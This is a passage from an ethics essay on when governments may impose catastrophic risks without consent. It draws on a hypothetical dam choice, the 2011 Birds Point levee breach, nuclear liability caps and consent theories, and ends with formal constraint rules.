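This proposal fits the constraint well, but it is not an absolute ban, because Unruh is concerned with how strong the reasons against harming are, and even strong reasons can be outweighed. The proposal also leaves some doubt about whether a risk can be offset by lowering other risks to the same person. If the government lowered the town's other risks by 1 percentage point, say by rebuilding a lethal road junction, the residents' overall chance of death would not rise. The government would then have shifted no risk onto them, by the subtraction at the start of this section. Yet Unruh states the proposal for each harm as well as each victim, which suggests there would still be some reason not to build the dam. The residents may also care about the difference between scattered road deaths and the loss of the whole town.

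### The Birds Point levee

The Mississippi and Ohio rivers meet at Cairo, Illinois. After a disastrous flood in 1927, Congress approved a floodway on the Missouri side, about 130,000 acres of farmland between two levees. In an extreme flood, army engineers can blow open the front levee at Birds Point and let the river spread over the fields.

The Army Corps of Engineers breached the New Madrid Floodway levee at 10:03 p.m. on 2 May 2011. The river at Cairo had reached a record 61.7 feet, and forecasters expected 63.5. According to USGS's *New Madrid Floodway before and after breach*, the level near the city fell by almost half a foot in the first hour. The authorities had already evacuated the floodway's 230 residents, so the engineers were shifting the loss of homes and livelihoods onto them more than a risk of death. The Corps' history cites an estimate of $85 million in lost crops. In PBS's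 *Levee Blast Floods Missouri Town, Spares Others Along the Mississippi*, Larry Larson, executive director of the Association of State Floodplain Managers, called the breach "sacrificing a few to save a lot". It is hard to say how much damage the breach prevented. KRCU Public Radio (2013) reported an army estimate of $234 billion in damage prevented during the 2011 flood, but that covers the whole system of levees and floodwalls.

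Measured against the status quo, the engineers plainly shifted risk, because they flooded land that a levee had been protecting. It is less clear whether they did so measured against what would otherwise have happened. By that morning the river was already running over the lowest parts of the levee, which stood at 60.5 feet on the Cairo gauge, and it was forecast to rise a foot above the rest, which stood at 62.5 feet. Much of the farmland would probably have flooded anyway, unless a levee elsewhere had failed first.

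The government's flooding rights complicate the case further. *Birds Point-New Madrid Floodway* (2011), an information paper from the month before the breach, records that by 1942 the government had bought easements giving it the right to flood 106,858 acres, at an average of $17 an acre. It bought a second round between 1968 and 1974 for $1 to $100 per tract. If the easements were valid, the owners had no right to dry land in an extreme flood, though such old payments may not amount to consent. St. Louis Public Radio (2011) reported that landowners who sued that year said they had never signed the easements. About 20,000 acres had no easement. A court had decided that water coming through a gap at the lower end of the levee would already have covered this land before anyone needed to open the floodway.

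The clearest shift of risk came much earlier, when Congress adopted the plan in 1928. Jadwin had chosen the floodway over higher levees partly because it was cheaper. A Missouri congressman objected that his constituents did not want their land to be a "dumping ground to protect Cairo", and one landowner went to court, saying he would no longer be able to sell his land or borrow against it. He lost, but his complaint shows that a risk can be costly long before any flood. Later governments kept the arrangement. A 1990 study found several alternatives technically feasible but not worth the money, and Congress never authorised a $140 million plan to replace the explosives with natural overflow.

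Edward Markham, who was Chief of Engineers when the army first used the floodway in 1937, came to reject the approach and told Congress that no plan was satisfactory if it relied on "deliberately turning floodwaters upon the homes and property of people", even if the government had paid in advance for the right to do so. His position is stricter than the constraint, which allows people to agree to a risk.

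Waiting also harmed people. ProPublica's *How the Army Corps' Hesitation Nearly Destroyed a City* describes Cairo as a poor, majority-black city of 2,800 people. The army's rules allowed it to open the floodway once the river passed 58 feet, if the levee system was at risk of failing. The river passed that level by 28 April, but the general in charge waited for days, and experts told ProPublica that the delay caused millions of dollars of avoidable damage around the city. The Corps' history partly supports the general, since his district commander advised on 28 April that the levees were not yet weak enough to justify opening the floodway. Still, if Cairo was entitled to the protection Congress had approved, each day of unjustified delay shifted risk from the farmers onto the city.

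### Caps on nuclear operators' liability

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident. The original limit was $560 million, of which the government would provide up to $500 million. By 2024 the limit was about $16 billion, to be paid by insurance and by the owners of all the country's large reactors. Victims cannot sue for more, although Congress has promised to consider further help. In 2016 the Japanese government put compensation for the Fukushima accident at 7.9 trillion yen, then roughly $70 billion. An American accident on that scale would leave victims and taxpayers with more than $50 billion of the losses.

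The liability cap shifts financial losses above the limit from the companies that run the reactors and profit from them to the public. It does not directly change the chance of a meltdown, but it may increase the physical risk, because companies have less financial reason to prevent losses they will never pay for.

Whether the people near a reactor are worse off also depends on the baseline. In *Duke Power v Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people who lived near two planned plants challenged the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability for nuclear accidents. The trial court found that the company would probably not finish the plants without the cap. Compared with having no plant, the cap exposed the residents to both the radiation and the uncompensated losses. The Supreme Court upheld the Act, but it compared the cap with unlimited liability, under which an owner might go bankrupt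 and pay less than the guaranteed fund. Japan, for example, sets no limit on what an operator owes, but Fukushima's operator could not pay by itself, and the government took control of the company in 2012.

Under Fletcher's principle the neighbours are entitled to full compensation, so the cap shifts all losses above the limit onto them. Even without a cap, if the company goes bankrupt, the neighbours bear the losses it can't pay. Requiring operators to hold much more insurance would move some of that loss back to the operators and their customers, but the people killed in an accident would still mostly be neighbours.

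## Consent, and what may stand in for it

The landowners who went to court over the New Madrid floodway said they had never signed the easements, and a similar dispute could undermine the justification for D. Apart from the water, only the residents' agreement makes D more acceptable than B. It therefore matters what counts as agreement, and whether anything can replace it when a government cannot get everyone's.

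### What makes consent valid

There is fairly wide agreement on the conditions for valid consent, at least in medicine. *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, a paper on medical experiments, lists them. The person must be competent to decide, have and understand the relevant information, choose voluntarily, and communicate the choice. Consent to a risk is voluntary only if the person can avoid the risk by refusing.

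How much a person must understand to give consent is disputed. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that people need to know only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. The last requirement is difficult to meet when they are consenting to a risk. A resident who hears only that D carries "a small risk of flooding" can't tell whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. It seems reasonable to expect the government to state the probability. If its engineers don't know it, the government can only say so, and the residents must then decide whether to accept a risk of unknown probability.

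Young children and some adults, such as people with severe dementia, are not competent to consent. An ordinary suburb has both, so "all of them" in D's row of the table cannot be literally true.

Consent differs from weaker kinds of participation because it includes the option to refuse. Amnesty International (2025) distinguishes three levels of participation in government decisions. The lowest is advance notice to the people affected, the next is consultation, and the highest is free, prior and informed consent. If officials consult the town about B and then overrule it, the town has not consented.

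### Why consent matters, and whether it has limits

Consent makes it permissible to do things to a person that would otherwise wrong them. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, who writes that consent turns "a battery into a football tackle, a theft into a gift". It does this by waiving a right, which is different from adding a benefit. Water and money make D a better deal for the suburb, but the residents still have a complaint about the danger unless they agree to D.

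*The Normative Power of Consent* describes two explanations of why people have this power. One is that it serves their interests. A householder would be worse off if anyone could walk in at any time, or if nobody could ever visit, so being able to decide case by case is useful. The other is that respecting people as independent agents means leaving such decisions to them.

Most rules for medical research set no upper limit on the risks that consenting adults may take to benefit others, and some philosophers think this is correct. *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* argues for a limit. Its example is a trial that exposes each of ten volunteers to a 50% risk of death and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. If enough people have the illness, the expected benefits could outweigh the five expected deaths, but the trial would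 still be wrong.

A common explanation is that such trials would damage public trust in medicine. The paper objects that this explanation would allow researchers to run the trial in secret, and proposes that consent itself has limits. People make mistakes, and they would hardly ever gain from the power to let others enslave them or play Russian roulette with them, so they are better off without it. A parallel argument from respect is that acting on someone's permission to do them terrible harm fails to take their other interests seriously.

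Neither argument gives an exact limit, so the paper leaves that to informed judgement and compares cases. Donating a kidney carries a 0.03% to 0.06% risk of death, and estimates for a kidney biopsy range from about 0.01% to 0.3%. The paper considers both acceptable for other people's benefit. The 1% risk in D is higher than any of these, but the limit applies only to net risk, which is the risk beyond what the person stands to gain. If the water lowers the residents' own chance of dying by more than 1 percentage point, they face no net risk. If it only fills their swimming pools, D may be over the limit even though everyone signed.

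The argument from mistakes shows at most that a limited power serves people better on average, so someone who has thought hard about a risk and wants to take it may find the argument insulting. The paper accepts that stopping climbers and skydivers may be disrespectful, since they often have no safer way to get what they value, but argues that research volunteers can usually do good in less dangerous ways. A cap is also a separate rule from the constraint, which forbids only risk imposed without consent, so the region could adopt one without the other.

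Each resident can also waive only their own complaint. Relatives elsewhere have not agreed to the risk, nor have other people in the region, which might lose a whole suburb in one night.

### The veto problem

In medicine, a single patient can veto some treatments even against the will of many expert doctors, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out. This works because a treatment usually involves one patient. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, calls scale one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology, since a dam or a power plant affects thousands of people.

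Hansson described the resulting dilemma in 2006. If everyone whom a project affects may refuse it, large projects are in effect forbidden. If not everyone may refuse, some people face the risks without having agreed. Hansson thinks anything short of a universal veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted in Häggström 2025, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*).

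D shows how quickly unanimity becomes impossible. Suppose each of the 10,000 residents is 99.9% likely to agree and they decide independently. The chance that all of them agree is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. On average, ten people would refuse. With 100 residents the chance of unanimity would be 90%, and with 1,000 it would be 37%. For 10,000 people to have an even chance of unanimity, each would have to be about 99.993% likely to agree.

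Real residents would not decide independently. Neighbours talk, which might make unanimity more likely, but they also bargain. D's expected net gain is 250 lives, worth $2.5 billion at $10 million per life, and anyone with a veto could hold out for a large share of that. Some residents might therefore refuse even if the dam didn't frighten them.

The region could offer the ten refusers new houses outside the flood's path. If they accept, everyone left below the dam has agreed. If they don't, the region could force them to move. They would lose their homes, but their lives would not be at risk. The constraint would allow this only if losing a home isn't catastrophic. Forced moves would also cast doubt on everyone else's agreement, because some who signed may have expected to lose their houses if they refused.

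Hansson had two further objections to using informed consent outside medicine. Officials often cannot say exactly who is affected, so they don't know whom to ask. And asking for consent invites people to accept or reject a finished plan, when they ought to help develop the alternatives. The residents in D could say yes or no to a dam with a 1 in 100 chance of bursting, but nobody asked them whether they would prefer a smaller dam as safe as C.

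The dilemma is a weaker objection to the constraint than to a general requirement of informed consent, because the constraint lets people veto only catastrophic risks. Nobody could use it to block a new road over noise. But if E's 1 in 10,000 chance of death counts as catastrophic, a million people have a veto over a power plant.

### Tacit consent

In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) thought that consent was the most promising way to justify centralised decisions that impose risks, but that governments could not get actual consent from large numbers of people. MacLean therefore described three other models of consent, each of which could justify more than the one before but was also more controversial. In general, a substitute for consent that depends less on what each person has actually agreed to can justify more policies, but it also resembles consent less.

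Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* describes tacit consent, which it calls implied consent, as agreement to one risk inferred from people's behaviour towards a similar one. If nearly everyone is willing to drive, and a power plant is no more dangerous than driving, then people have apparently shown that they accept that much danger. This approach is attractive because officials rely on people's real choices instead of judging for themselves what people ought to accept. Cost-benefit analysis can rest on the same idea, because the value per statistical life is based on what people will pay for their own safety.

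Wong objects that this assumes people hold the same values in different parts of life, such as markets and public decisions, and that those values don't change over time. Drivers choose when to drive and benefit from the trip, whereas the town below B would face the danger without choosing it or getting the water. Comparing technologies by their level of risk also requires an objective measure of risk, which may not exist when nobody knows the probabilities. If experts can use such a measure to infer what people have consented to, they don't need to ask the people at risk.

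Another argument from tacit consent is that people accept a danger by staying where they are. That may be fair to someone who knowingly buys a cheap house below an existing dam and could have bought elsewhere, but it isn't fair to the people in the town, who were there before the dam. Some will stay because they can't afford to leave, and moving would itself be a loss caused by the dam.

### Payment and wages

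Someone who takes money for a risk has actually chosen it and has received part of the gain. Some ethicists think morality requires nothing more of dangerous work, provided the workers know the risks. Hughes (2018) disagrees in *Paying People to Risk Life or Limb*. Hughes starts from the doctrine of double effect, under which an intended harm is harder to justify than one that is merely foreseen, and extends it to risks.

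In Hughes's example, a couple drive up a mountain in a storm to reach their holiday cabin. They foresee the risk, but it is not part of their plan. They then realise they have forgotten the truffles for dinner, and pay a courier 50% more than usual to bring some up the same road. The courier has plenty of safer work, so the extra pay is the only reason to go. Hughes concludes that the courier takes the risk as a means to the money, and that it is normally wrong to make such an offer. The offer would be acceptable if the hazard pay were necessary for some very great good, or if the courier had another reason to go, such as bringing supplies to a clinic. By the same reasoning, employers usually should not skip an expensive safety measure and pay their workers more instead, even if the workers would rather have the money.

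D probably passes this test, because the residents can accept the dam for the sake of the water. If the water went elsewhere and they received only cash, they would be more like the truffle courier, though the region could cite the 350 lives the dam saves. But the courier probably does not intend the risk. If the storm cleared and the couple still paid the extra 50%, the courier would be delighted. The danger explains why the couple have to offer more, but the courier has no use for it.

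A more familiar worry is that people in a poor suburb may sign because they need the money for rent. This doesn't necessarily invalidate their consent, any more than desperation invalidates a patient's consent to surgery. But a government that looks for the cheapest consent will tend to find it among the poorest people and build the dams above their homes.

A payment can also bind people who never received it. People who later bought land in the New Madrid floodway may have paid less because of the easements, which would be a reason to hold them to the bargain, but their children and tenants made no such bargain.

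Endörfer thinks that requiring compensation after an accident could be an important part of a compromise over highly beneficial activities, since banning them would mean giving up a great deal. Compensation may well make an imposed risk fairer, but it doesn't show that anyone agreed to the risk.

### Hypothetical consent

Hypothetical consent is agreement that people haven't given but would give under suitable conditions. Doctors normally need permission to give a blood transfusion, but they may give one to an unconscious patient because the patient would surely have agreed. Enoch also gives the example of someone about to step onto an unstable bridge. A bystander knows the danger, but the two don't share a language. It seems permissible for the bystander to hold the person back, even if they protest, because they would agree if they knew about the danger.

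Enoch sets out two objections. One is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect unless someone uses it. Water that would have been there under other conditions is no use to a thirsty person. The other objection is that hypothetical consent does no work. The transfusion is supposed to be permissible because the patient would consent. But the patient would consent because of certain reasons, such as wanting to go on living. So the transfusion is permissible because of those reasons, and the doctors could have relied on them without mentioning consent. (Contractualists, who judge policies by the reasons each person has to object, do rely on such reasons directly.)

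Enoch answers that people who value autonomy want two things, to have the final say over what happens to them and to have what happens fit their own deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can help with the fit but can't provide the final say. This is plausible about the patient, who can't have the final say anyway. It doesn't help B much, because the people in the town are conscious and easy to find, so the government can ask them whether they agree.

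The result also depends on what the imaginary choosers know. Suppose the region's residents must choose a policy without knowing where they live. Under B, each has a 1% chance of living in the town and, if so, a 1% chance of dying in the flood, for a total risk of 1 in 10,000. Each also has a 4 in 10,000 chance of being among the 400 people the dam saves. Anyone who cares only about surviving would choose B. Once the people in the town learn their address, they have good reason to refuse. Choosers who don't know their address would rank all five policies by net expected lives saved, which is the ranking the constraint is meant to limit. Wong similarly argues that hypothetical consent gets its force from the conditions it assumes, and that people with different ideas of a good society may not accept the same conditions.

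Philip Kitcher and James Fishkin have suggested that on some scientific questions, policy should follow what the public would decide if it were well informed. Keren replies that this hypothetical decision might be evidence about which policy is best, but has no authority of its own. That seems right. If a careful study found that an informed town would accept B, the government would have a good reason to inform the town and then ask for its consent.

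David Estlund's idea of "normative consent" goes further by treating people as having consented if it would be wrong of them to refuse. Manson discusses its use for organ donation after death, where it would overturn the usual assumption that doctors may not take organs without consent. Normative consent might justify C, which saves 250 lives and gives each person in the town a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, because refusing could be selfish. It offers little support for B, where the chance of death is 1 in 100 and refusal is much easier to defend. Even in C, however, the justification seems to come entirely from a duty to help others, and governments would be tempted to use the idea to disregard any refusal they considered wrong.

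### Votes and elected governments

A vote records what people actually think, and unlike a requirement of unanimity, it has a reasonable chance of producing a yes. But the result depends on who votes. The town has 1% of the region's population, so if the whole region votes on B, everyone in the town could vote no and B could still win by 99 to 1.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a central defence of democracy rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. The theorem holds that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of a large group is very likely to be right. This may be a reason to trust a majority on a factual question that everyone is honestly trying to answer, such as whether the dam will hold. But most of the voters live elsewhere in the region and stand to gain if the town bears the risk, so the theorem gives no reason to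 trust them on whether it should.

It would be fairer to let only the exposed people vote. Swedish law does something similar by giving each municipality a veto over any repository for spent nuclear fuel in its territory. When the nuclear industry's waste company applied in 2011 to build one in Östhammar, it needed approval from both the municipality and the national government.

If D's suburb voted on the dam and 99.9% were in favour, the result would be 9,990 to 10. Most people would probably accept that result. The ten would still face a 1 in 100 chance of death that they had voted against, and anyone who thinks the outvoted town in B has a complaint must explain why these ten don't. They share in the water, and everyone who outvoted them faces the same danger. This weakens their complaint considerably, but they still haven't consented.

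Letting elected governments decide moves the decision further away from the people at risk. The case for this is largely practical, since nobody has time to study every hazard, and people who lose one decision can hope to win others. Wong discusses a proposal of this kind by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, who had earlier wanted informed consent for geoengineering research. They later held that decisions are legitimate if they come from legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. The condition about moral rights leaves open whether consent is required. If people have a right not to face catastrophic risks without their consent, the institutions have to respect it, and an election cannot replace the consent. Anyone who denies that people have this right has to show on other grounds that they don't.

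Wong also distinguishes whether a decision is legitimate from whether imposing the risk on particular individuals is justified. Elections bear mainly on legitimacy. A parliament could have the right to decide about B and still wrong the town by approving it.

### A risk to everyone on Earth

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change, would affect everyone alive and many later generations. Under the Oxford Principles, a set of proposed rules, researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects and "ideally obtain" their prior informed consent.

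Wong considers explicit consent practically impossible to get for many kinds of geoengineering. If someone sprayed sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, nobody could opt out. Researchers also could not fully inform people, because they don't know the probabilities of many of the effects. Tacit consent is little better, because it would have to be inferred from people's acceptance of a familiar technology with comparable risks, and such a technology is hard to find. Hypothetical consent would be the easiest to apply, but geoengineering could change the conditions of human life so much that people would judge it by their idea of a good society, and they disagree about that.

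Wong does not conclude that geoengineering must be illegitimate. Wong traces the demand for explicit consent to an ideal of democracy in which decisions are legitimate only if everyone subject to them can take part in discussing them. People who prefer representative democracy may accept hypothetical consent to the institutions that decide. Wong describes two ways for a government to choose a model of consent. It could start from a theory of democracy and defend whichever kind of consent fits it, or it could consider the particular technology and the political beliefs of the people affected. This second, contextual approach would favour another model if a technology affects too many people for explicit consent to be possible.

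The contextual approach is a reasonable account of legitimacy, Wong's main subject, but it has an odd consequence when used to justify a risk to the individuals who bear it. A scheme that endangered one village might need the explicit consent of every villager, while a scheme that endangered the planet could go ahead with something weaker. The villagers would lose their right to refuse simply because billions of other people were in danger too.

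People haven't consented to the effects of climate change, and a ban on geoengineering might leave them with more of those effects. Defenders of the constraint would have to answer this objection if they insisted that a government may not act when it can't obtain consent. Häggström regards geoengineering as perhaps the closest analogy in the literature to deploying superhuman AI, and would replace individual consent with democratic approval in both cases.

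### People who cannot be asked

Parents normally decide for young children, but medical ethics limits the risks they may accept on a child's behalf. According to *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, the rules for research on children allow net risks that are minimal or only slightly higher. On a popular interpretation, a risk is minimal if it is no greater than the risks children face in daily life, which include a very small chance of death.

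A 1 in 100 chance of death is far more than minimal, so by this standard the parents' signatures would not alone make D acceptable. The children would have to gain enough from the dam themselves, as they might if the people it saves all lived in the suburb. Otherwise the region might have to move families with children out before it fills the reservoir.

The standard for children also helps decide which risks need consent at all. If we may expose a child to the ordinary dangers of life for other people's benefit, it is hard to see why an adult should be able to veto them. A 1 in 10,000 chance of death, spread over the lifetime of the power plant in E, may well be small enough not to need consent.

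Foreigners can speak for themselves but usually have no vote. Suppose the town below B were across a border. Its own government could accept the dam by treaty, and if that government were democratic, the treaty would have about as much force as any other decision by elected representatives. If it were a dictatorship that kept the payment, the treaty would show only that two governments had made a deal that put the town at risk. No elected body represents everyone in the world, so Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer's condition is very difficult to meet when a risk is global.

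Future people are a problem even for D, because others will live below the dam after the residents who signed. Newcomers can find out about the dam before they move in, but people born there can't, and nobody can ask for their consent before they exist. If the lack of their consent counted as a refusal, the constraint would forbid any lasting project that might kill someone in a later generation.

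Another view is that consent does not apply to future people. *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (Gunderson 2008) argues that the principle of informed consent gives no reason to restrict genetic changes that later generations would inherit. Even if this is right, it need not leave future people unprotected. Infants can't consent either, so medical ethics sets a stricter limit on the risks researchers may impose on them. A government could do the same for people not yet born.

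A more puzzling difficulty is that a policy may determine who comes to exist. If the region builds B, people will take different jobs, meet different partners and have children at different times. After a century, perhaps nobody in the town would have existed without the dam. Suppose it then bursts and kills a woman of forty who would never have been born if the region had not built it. As long as her life was worth living, it is hard to say that the dam made her worse off. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

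It also causes a problem for measuring added risk by subtracting a baseline risk. If the baseline is a region without the dam, the woman doesn't exist in it, so she has no baseline risk to subtract. Treating that risk as zero doesn't help, because it would imply that her parents shifted a risk of death onto her by having her.

Using entitlements as the baseline gives a better answer. The woman is entitled to a reasonably safe home whoever she is, so she has a complaint if the dam leaves her home less safe than that, even though she owes her existence to the dam. This is probably the best reply for a defender of the constraint, but it requires an account of what future people are entitled to.

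Knutsson (2025) argues in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that it is especially hard to justify exposing people to a risk of great harm for a "pure benefit", meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad. A driver may put pedestrians at slightly more risk to get an injured person to hospital, but not to make someone else's pleasure more intense. This counts against another justification governments might give for a risk, which is that the policy would bring happy people into existence. The existence of an extra happy person may be a pure benefit. The water from B is not, because it would save 400 people from dying.

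## Stating the constraint formally

Two people can accept the one-sentence principle and still disagree about what the region may build, because they define catastrophe, the baseline or consent differently. Writing the principle as a formula makes them state their definitions and lets them calculate what the region would give up under each one.

### The admissible set

Let X be the set of policies the region can choose from, {A, B, C, D, E}, and let b be the baseline, which in this example is doing nothing. For each person i and each policy x, let rᵢ(x) be that person's probability of catastrophic harm if the region adopts x. In this notation, the added risk for person i is

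aᵢ(x) = rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(b)

Let K(x) be the group of people who have validly consented to x. K(D) contains all 10,000 residents of the suburb, and K(x) is empty for the other policies. The group has to depend on the policy, because someone who agrees to one dam has not thereby agreed to another.

The last ingredient is a limit, t, on the risk that a policy may add for anyone who has not consented. The admissible set is

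M(t) = {x in X : aᵢ(x) ≤ t for every person i outside K(x)}

The region then adopts the policy in M(t) with the highest V(x), the net expected number of lives saved.

V does not appear in the definition of M(t), so no benefit, however large, can bring an excluded policy back. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, similarly defines a moral constraint so that whether an act is forbidden depends only on the features that make it right or wrong, such as whether it respects people, and not on how much good it does. Lowry and Peterson (2012), in *Cost-benefit analysis and non-utilitarian ethics*, argue that analysts can respect even absolute moral rights by adding "input filters" or "output filters" to a cost-benefit analysis.

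aᵢ can count deaths from every cause (the broad count) or only the deaths that the policy causes (the narrow count). If E's benefits reach everyone equally, everyone is safer on balance, so E's added risk is negative on the broad count but 1 in 10,000 on the narrow count. The first four versions of the constraint below use the narrow count, so that a benefit cannot cancel out a danger. The fifth uses the broad count.

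### Five versions

The last column of the table shows how many expected lives the region gives up by not building B, whose net figure is 300.

| Version | Rule | Policies that pass | Choice | Lives forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Zero risk | No added risk for anyone who has not consented | A, D | D | 50 |
| 2. Disaster cap | At most a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more unconsenting people | A, C, D, E | E | 10 |
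| 3. Personal cap | At most 1 in 100,000 added risk for each unconsenting person | A, D | D | 50 |
| 4. Disaster minimisation | The lowest possible chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more unconsenting people, with lives saved as the tie-breaker | A, D and E tie | E | 10 |
| 5. No expected losers | Nobody worse off in expectation than in the baseline | A, E and perhaps D | E | 10 |

The zero-risk rule sets t at 0. Lee-Stronach calls this kind of rule "Positive Probability" and notes that every act has some chance of breaking it, which causes the paralysis problem. At the opposite extreme, a rule could forbid only acts that are certain to cause the harm. None of the five policies is certain to kill any particular person, so the region could build B under that rule. Both caps are compromises that set a fixed limit between these extremes.

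The personal cap rules out E because the power plant's lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 is ten times the limit. But if the plant runs for 50 years, that risk averages 1 in 500,000 a year, so a cap of 1 in 100,000 per year would allow E. A dam with the same lifespan as C would also pass, while B, at about 1 in 5,000 a year, would still fail. Switching from a lifetime cap to an annual one would therefore change the region's choice from D to E.

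The disaster cap is much less sensitive to refusals than the rules that protect each person. Suppose ten people in the suburb refuse D. Under the zero-risk rule or the personal cap, D becomes inadmissible, only A is left, and the region gives up all 300 lives. Under the disaster cap, D stays admissible because a flood would kill only ten people who had not consented. D would stay admissible even with 999 refusals. The disaster cap avoids the veto problem by giving those 999 people no protection.

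Disaster minimisation resembles a rule from finance. According to *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026), Roy proposed a "safety-first" rule in 1952 for choosing the investment portfolio with the lowest probability of falling below a disaster level. Other approaches in that tradition require a minimum probability of staying safe, which is closer to a cap on the probability of disaster.

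A cap can be applied to one policy at a time, but disaster minimisation depends on the alternatives. If B and C were the only options, the region would have to build C. If it could also do nothing, it would have to choose that, losing 249 lives to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flood. Lee-Stronach distinguishes these two kinds of prohibition, one based only on an act's own possible outcomes and the other based partly on what else the person could do.

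Under disaster minimisation, there is also no risk too small to count. The table treats E's deaths as separate events. If they counted as one event because a single decision caused them, E would have a chance of killing 1,000 people. With 100 expected deaths, that chance is below 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰ but not zero, so the region would have to choose D over E and give up 40 lives to avoid it.

For the fifth version, Morgan-Knapp argues in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (2015) that regulators should allow a socially beneficial risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. E passes if its benefits reach everyone equally. If all 390 people it saves are patients on ventilators, everyone else faces a net risk of 1 in 10,000, and E passes only if cheaper electricity makes up for that. At $10 million per statistical life, the cheaper electricity would have to be worth $1,000 to each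 of them.

Whether D passes depends on who gains from the water and whether payment counts. If the 350 people it saves all live in the suburb, the residents are safer on balance and D passes without any payment. If those people live elsewhere, each resident faces a 1 in 100 chance of death and gets money in return. Morgan-Knapp would count the money, since the rule can be satisfied either by imposing strict safety standards or by redirecting some of an activity's benefits to the people who would otherwise lose. At the same value per statistical life, each resident would need $100,000. The true figure is probably higher, because that value is based on what people will pay to avoid tiny risks.

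Once payment counts, however, the same rule protects people's interests without giving them the power to refuse, so it could permit B. The government could give everyone in the town $100,000, or $1 billion altogether, whether or not they wanted the dam. The 400 lives B saves are worth $4 billion by the same measure, so the rest of the region could afford it. If the payment left the residents no worse off in expectation, B would be admissible and would rank first.

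### The cost in lives

The value lost by imposing a constraint is the value of the best policy in X minus the value of the best policy in the admissible set.

Under the personal cap, the cost changes in steps as the limit becomes looser:

| Limit on each unconsenting person's added risk | Best admissible policy | Lives forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 | D | 50 |
| From 1 in 10,000 to just below 1 in 100 | E | 10 |
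| 1 in 100 or more | B | 0 |

Tightening the limit from 1 in 200 to 1 in 9,000 leads to no extra deaths, because no policy has a risk between those figures. Tightening it slightly further, to 1 in 11,000, leads to 40 extra deaths. Officials therefore need to know what else they could build before they can tell whether a limit would lead to many extra deaths.

Replacing B with E loses 10 expected lives on net, but the separate effects on the town and on everyone else are much larger. Under B the town loses 100 expected lives and everyone else gains 400. Under E, if the benefits and pollution reach everyone equally, the town gains about 3 and everyone else gains about 287. The town therefore gains about 103 lives from the change, and the rest of the region loses about 113. Someone who thinks only the total matters will see a loss of 10, while someone who thinks the region had no right to the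 100 lives in the town will deny that the region can complain about the full 113.

Nothing limits the cost. If B saved 4,000 lives, the region would give up 3,610 by building E.

### Why a heavy penalty is different

A heavy penalty on unconsented deaths would limit this cost, but, like the earlier penalty that counted each death as three, it lets B back in once B saves enough lives. If each unconsented death counts as k deaths and B saves S lives, B beats D whenever

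S > 250 + 100k

With k = 10, the government rejects B if it would save 400 lives but builds it if it would save 2,000. The threshold is 1,250 lives, and a larger k raises this threshold but does not remove it.

No value of k would reproduce the choice of E under the disaster cap, even if k is chosen to suit the policies on offer. B and E have the same expected number of unconsented deaths, so every value of k lowers both scores by the same amount and B stays 10 ahead. As k rises, the region switches directly from B to D at k = 1.5.

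The government could instead penalise the chance of a disaster. That would get E chosen, since E has no such chance, but it can fail with other policies. Suppose the power plant is unavailable and the region can build a medium dam, F, above the town. F has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the town and saves a net 252 lives. The disaster cap allows F, which narrowly beats D. Now replace the cap with a penalty of c multiplied by the chance of disaster:

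- B scores 300 − 0.01c
- D scores 250
- F scores 252 − 0.001c

F beats D only if the penalty c is below 2,000, and beats B only if c is above about 5,333. No value of c meets both conditions, so the region never builds F. It builds B if c is below 5,000 and D if c is above 5,000.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that this can happen in mathematical optimisation. Engineers training neural networks often add a penalty for unsafe or unfair behaviour to the score that the network is trained to improve. The paper gives a simple problem in which every penalty produces a solution that either breaks the limit or satisfies it by far more than necessary, which greatly reduces performance. The right penalty does exist in problems with a suitably regular shape, but finding it may take many attempts. In one example, engineers had to train a network seven times before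 it came acceptably close to the required limit.

Their other objection is about accountability. Outsiders can check a stated limit, and anyone who relaxes it has to do so openly. Lowering a penalty has the same effect but can pass for a technical adjustment. An official who wanted to build B could reduce k from 1.6 to 1.4, which would raise B's score from 240 to 260 and put it ahead of D. Few people in the town would notice that change, but they would probably notice if the government raised the permitted chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

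Ramirez and colleagues do recommend penalties when a requirement is really a preference that people are willing to trade against other things. A critic of the constraint could say that safety from dams is such a preference.

### The lexical utility model

Disaster minimisation gives one aim lexical priority over another. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith explains the idea with a choice between killing one innocent person and giving other people mild headaches. If life has lexical priority, one must choose the headaches, however many people get them.

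The simplest way to express this constraint in terms of expected value is to assign a disaster a value of minus infinity. Smith shows why that fails with the example of a doctor who can cure a patient with any of three drugs, whose chances of causing a fatal reaction are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should obviously use the safest. But any positive probability multiplied by minus infinity is minus infinity, so all three drugs have the same expected value. In the region, B and C would also tie, even though B is a hundred times as likely to destroy the town.

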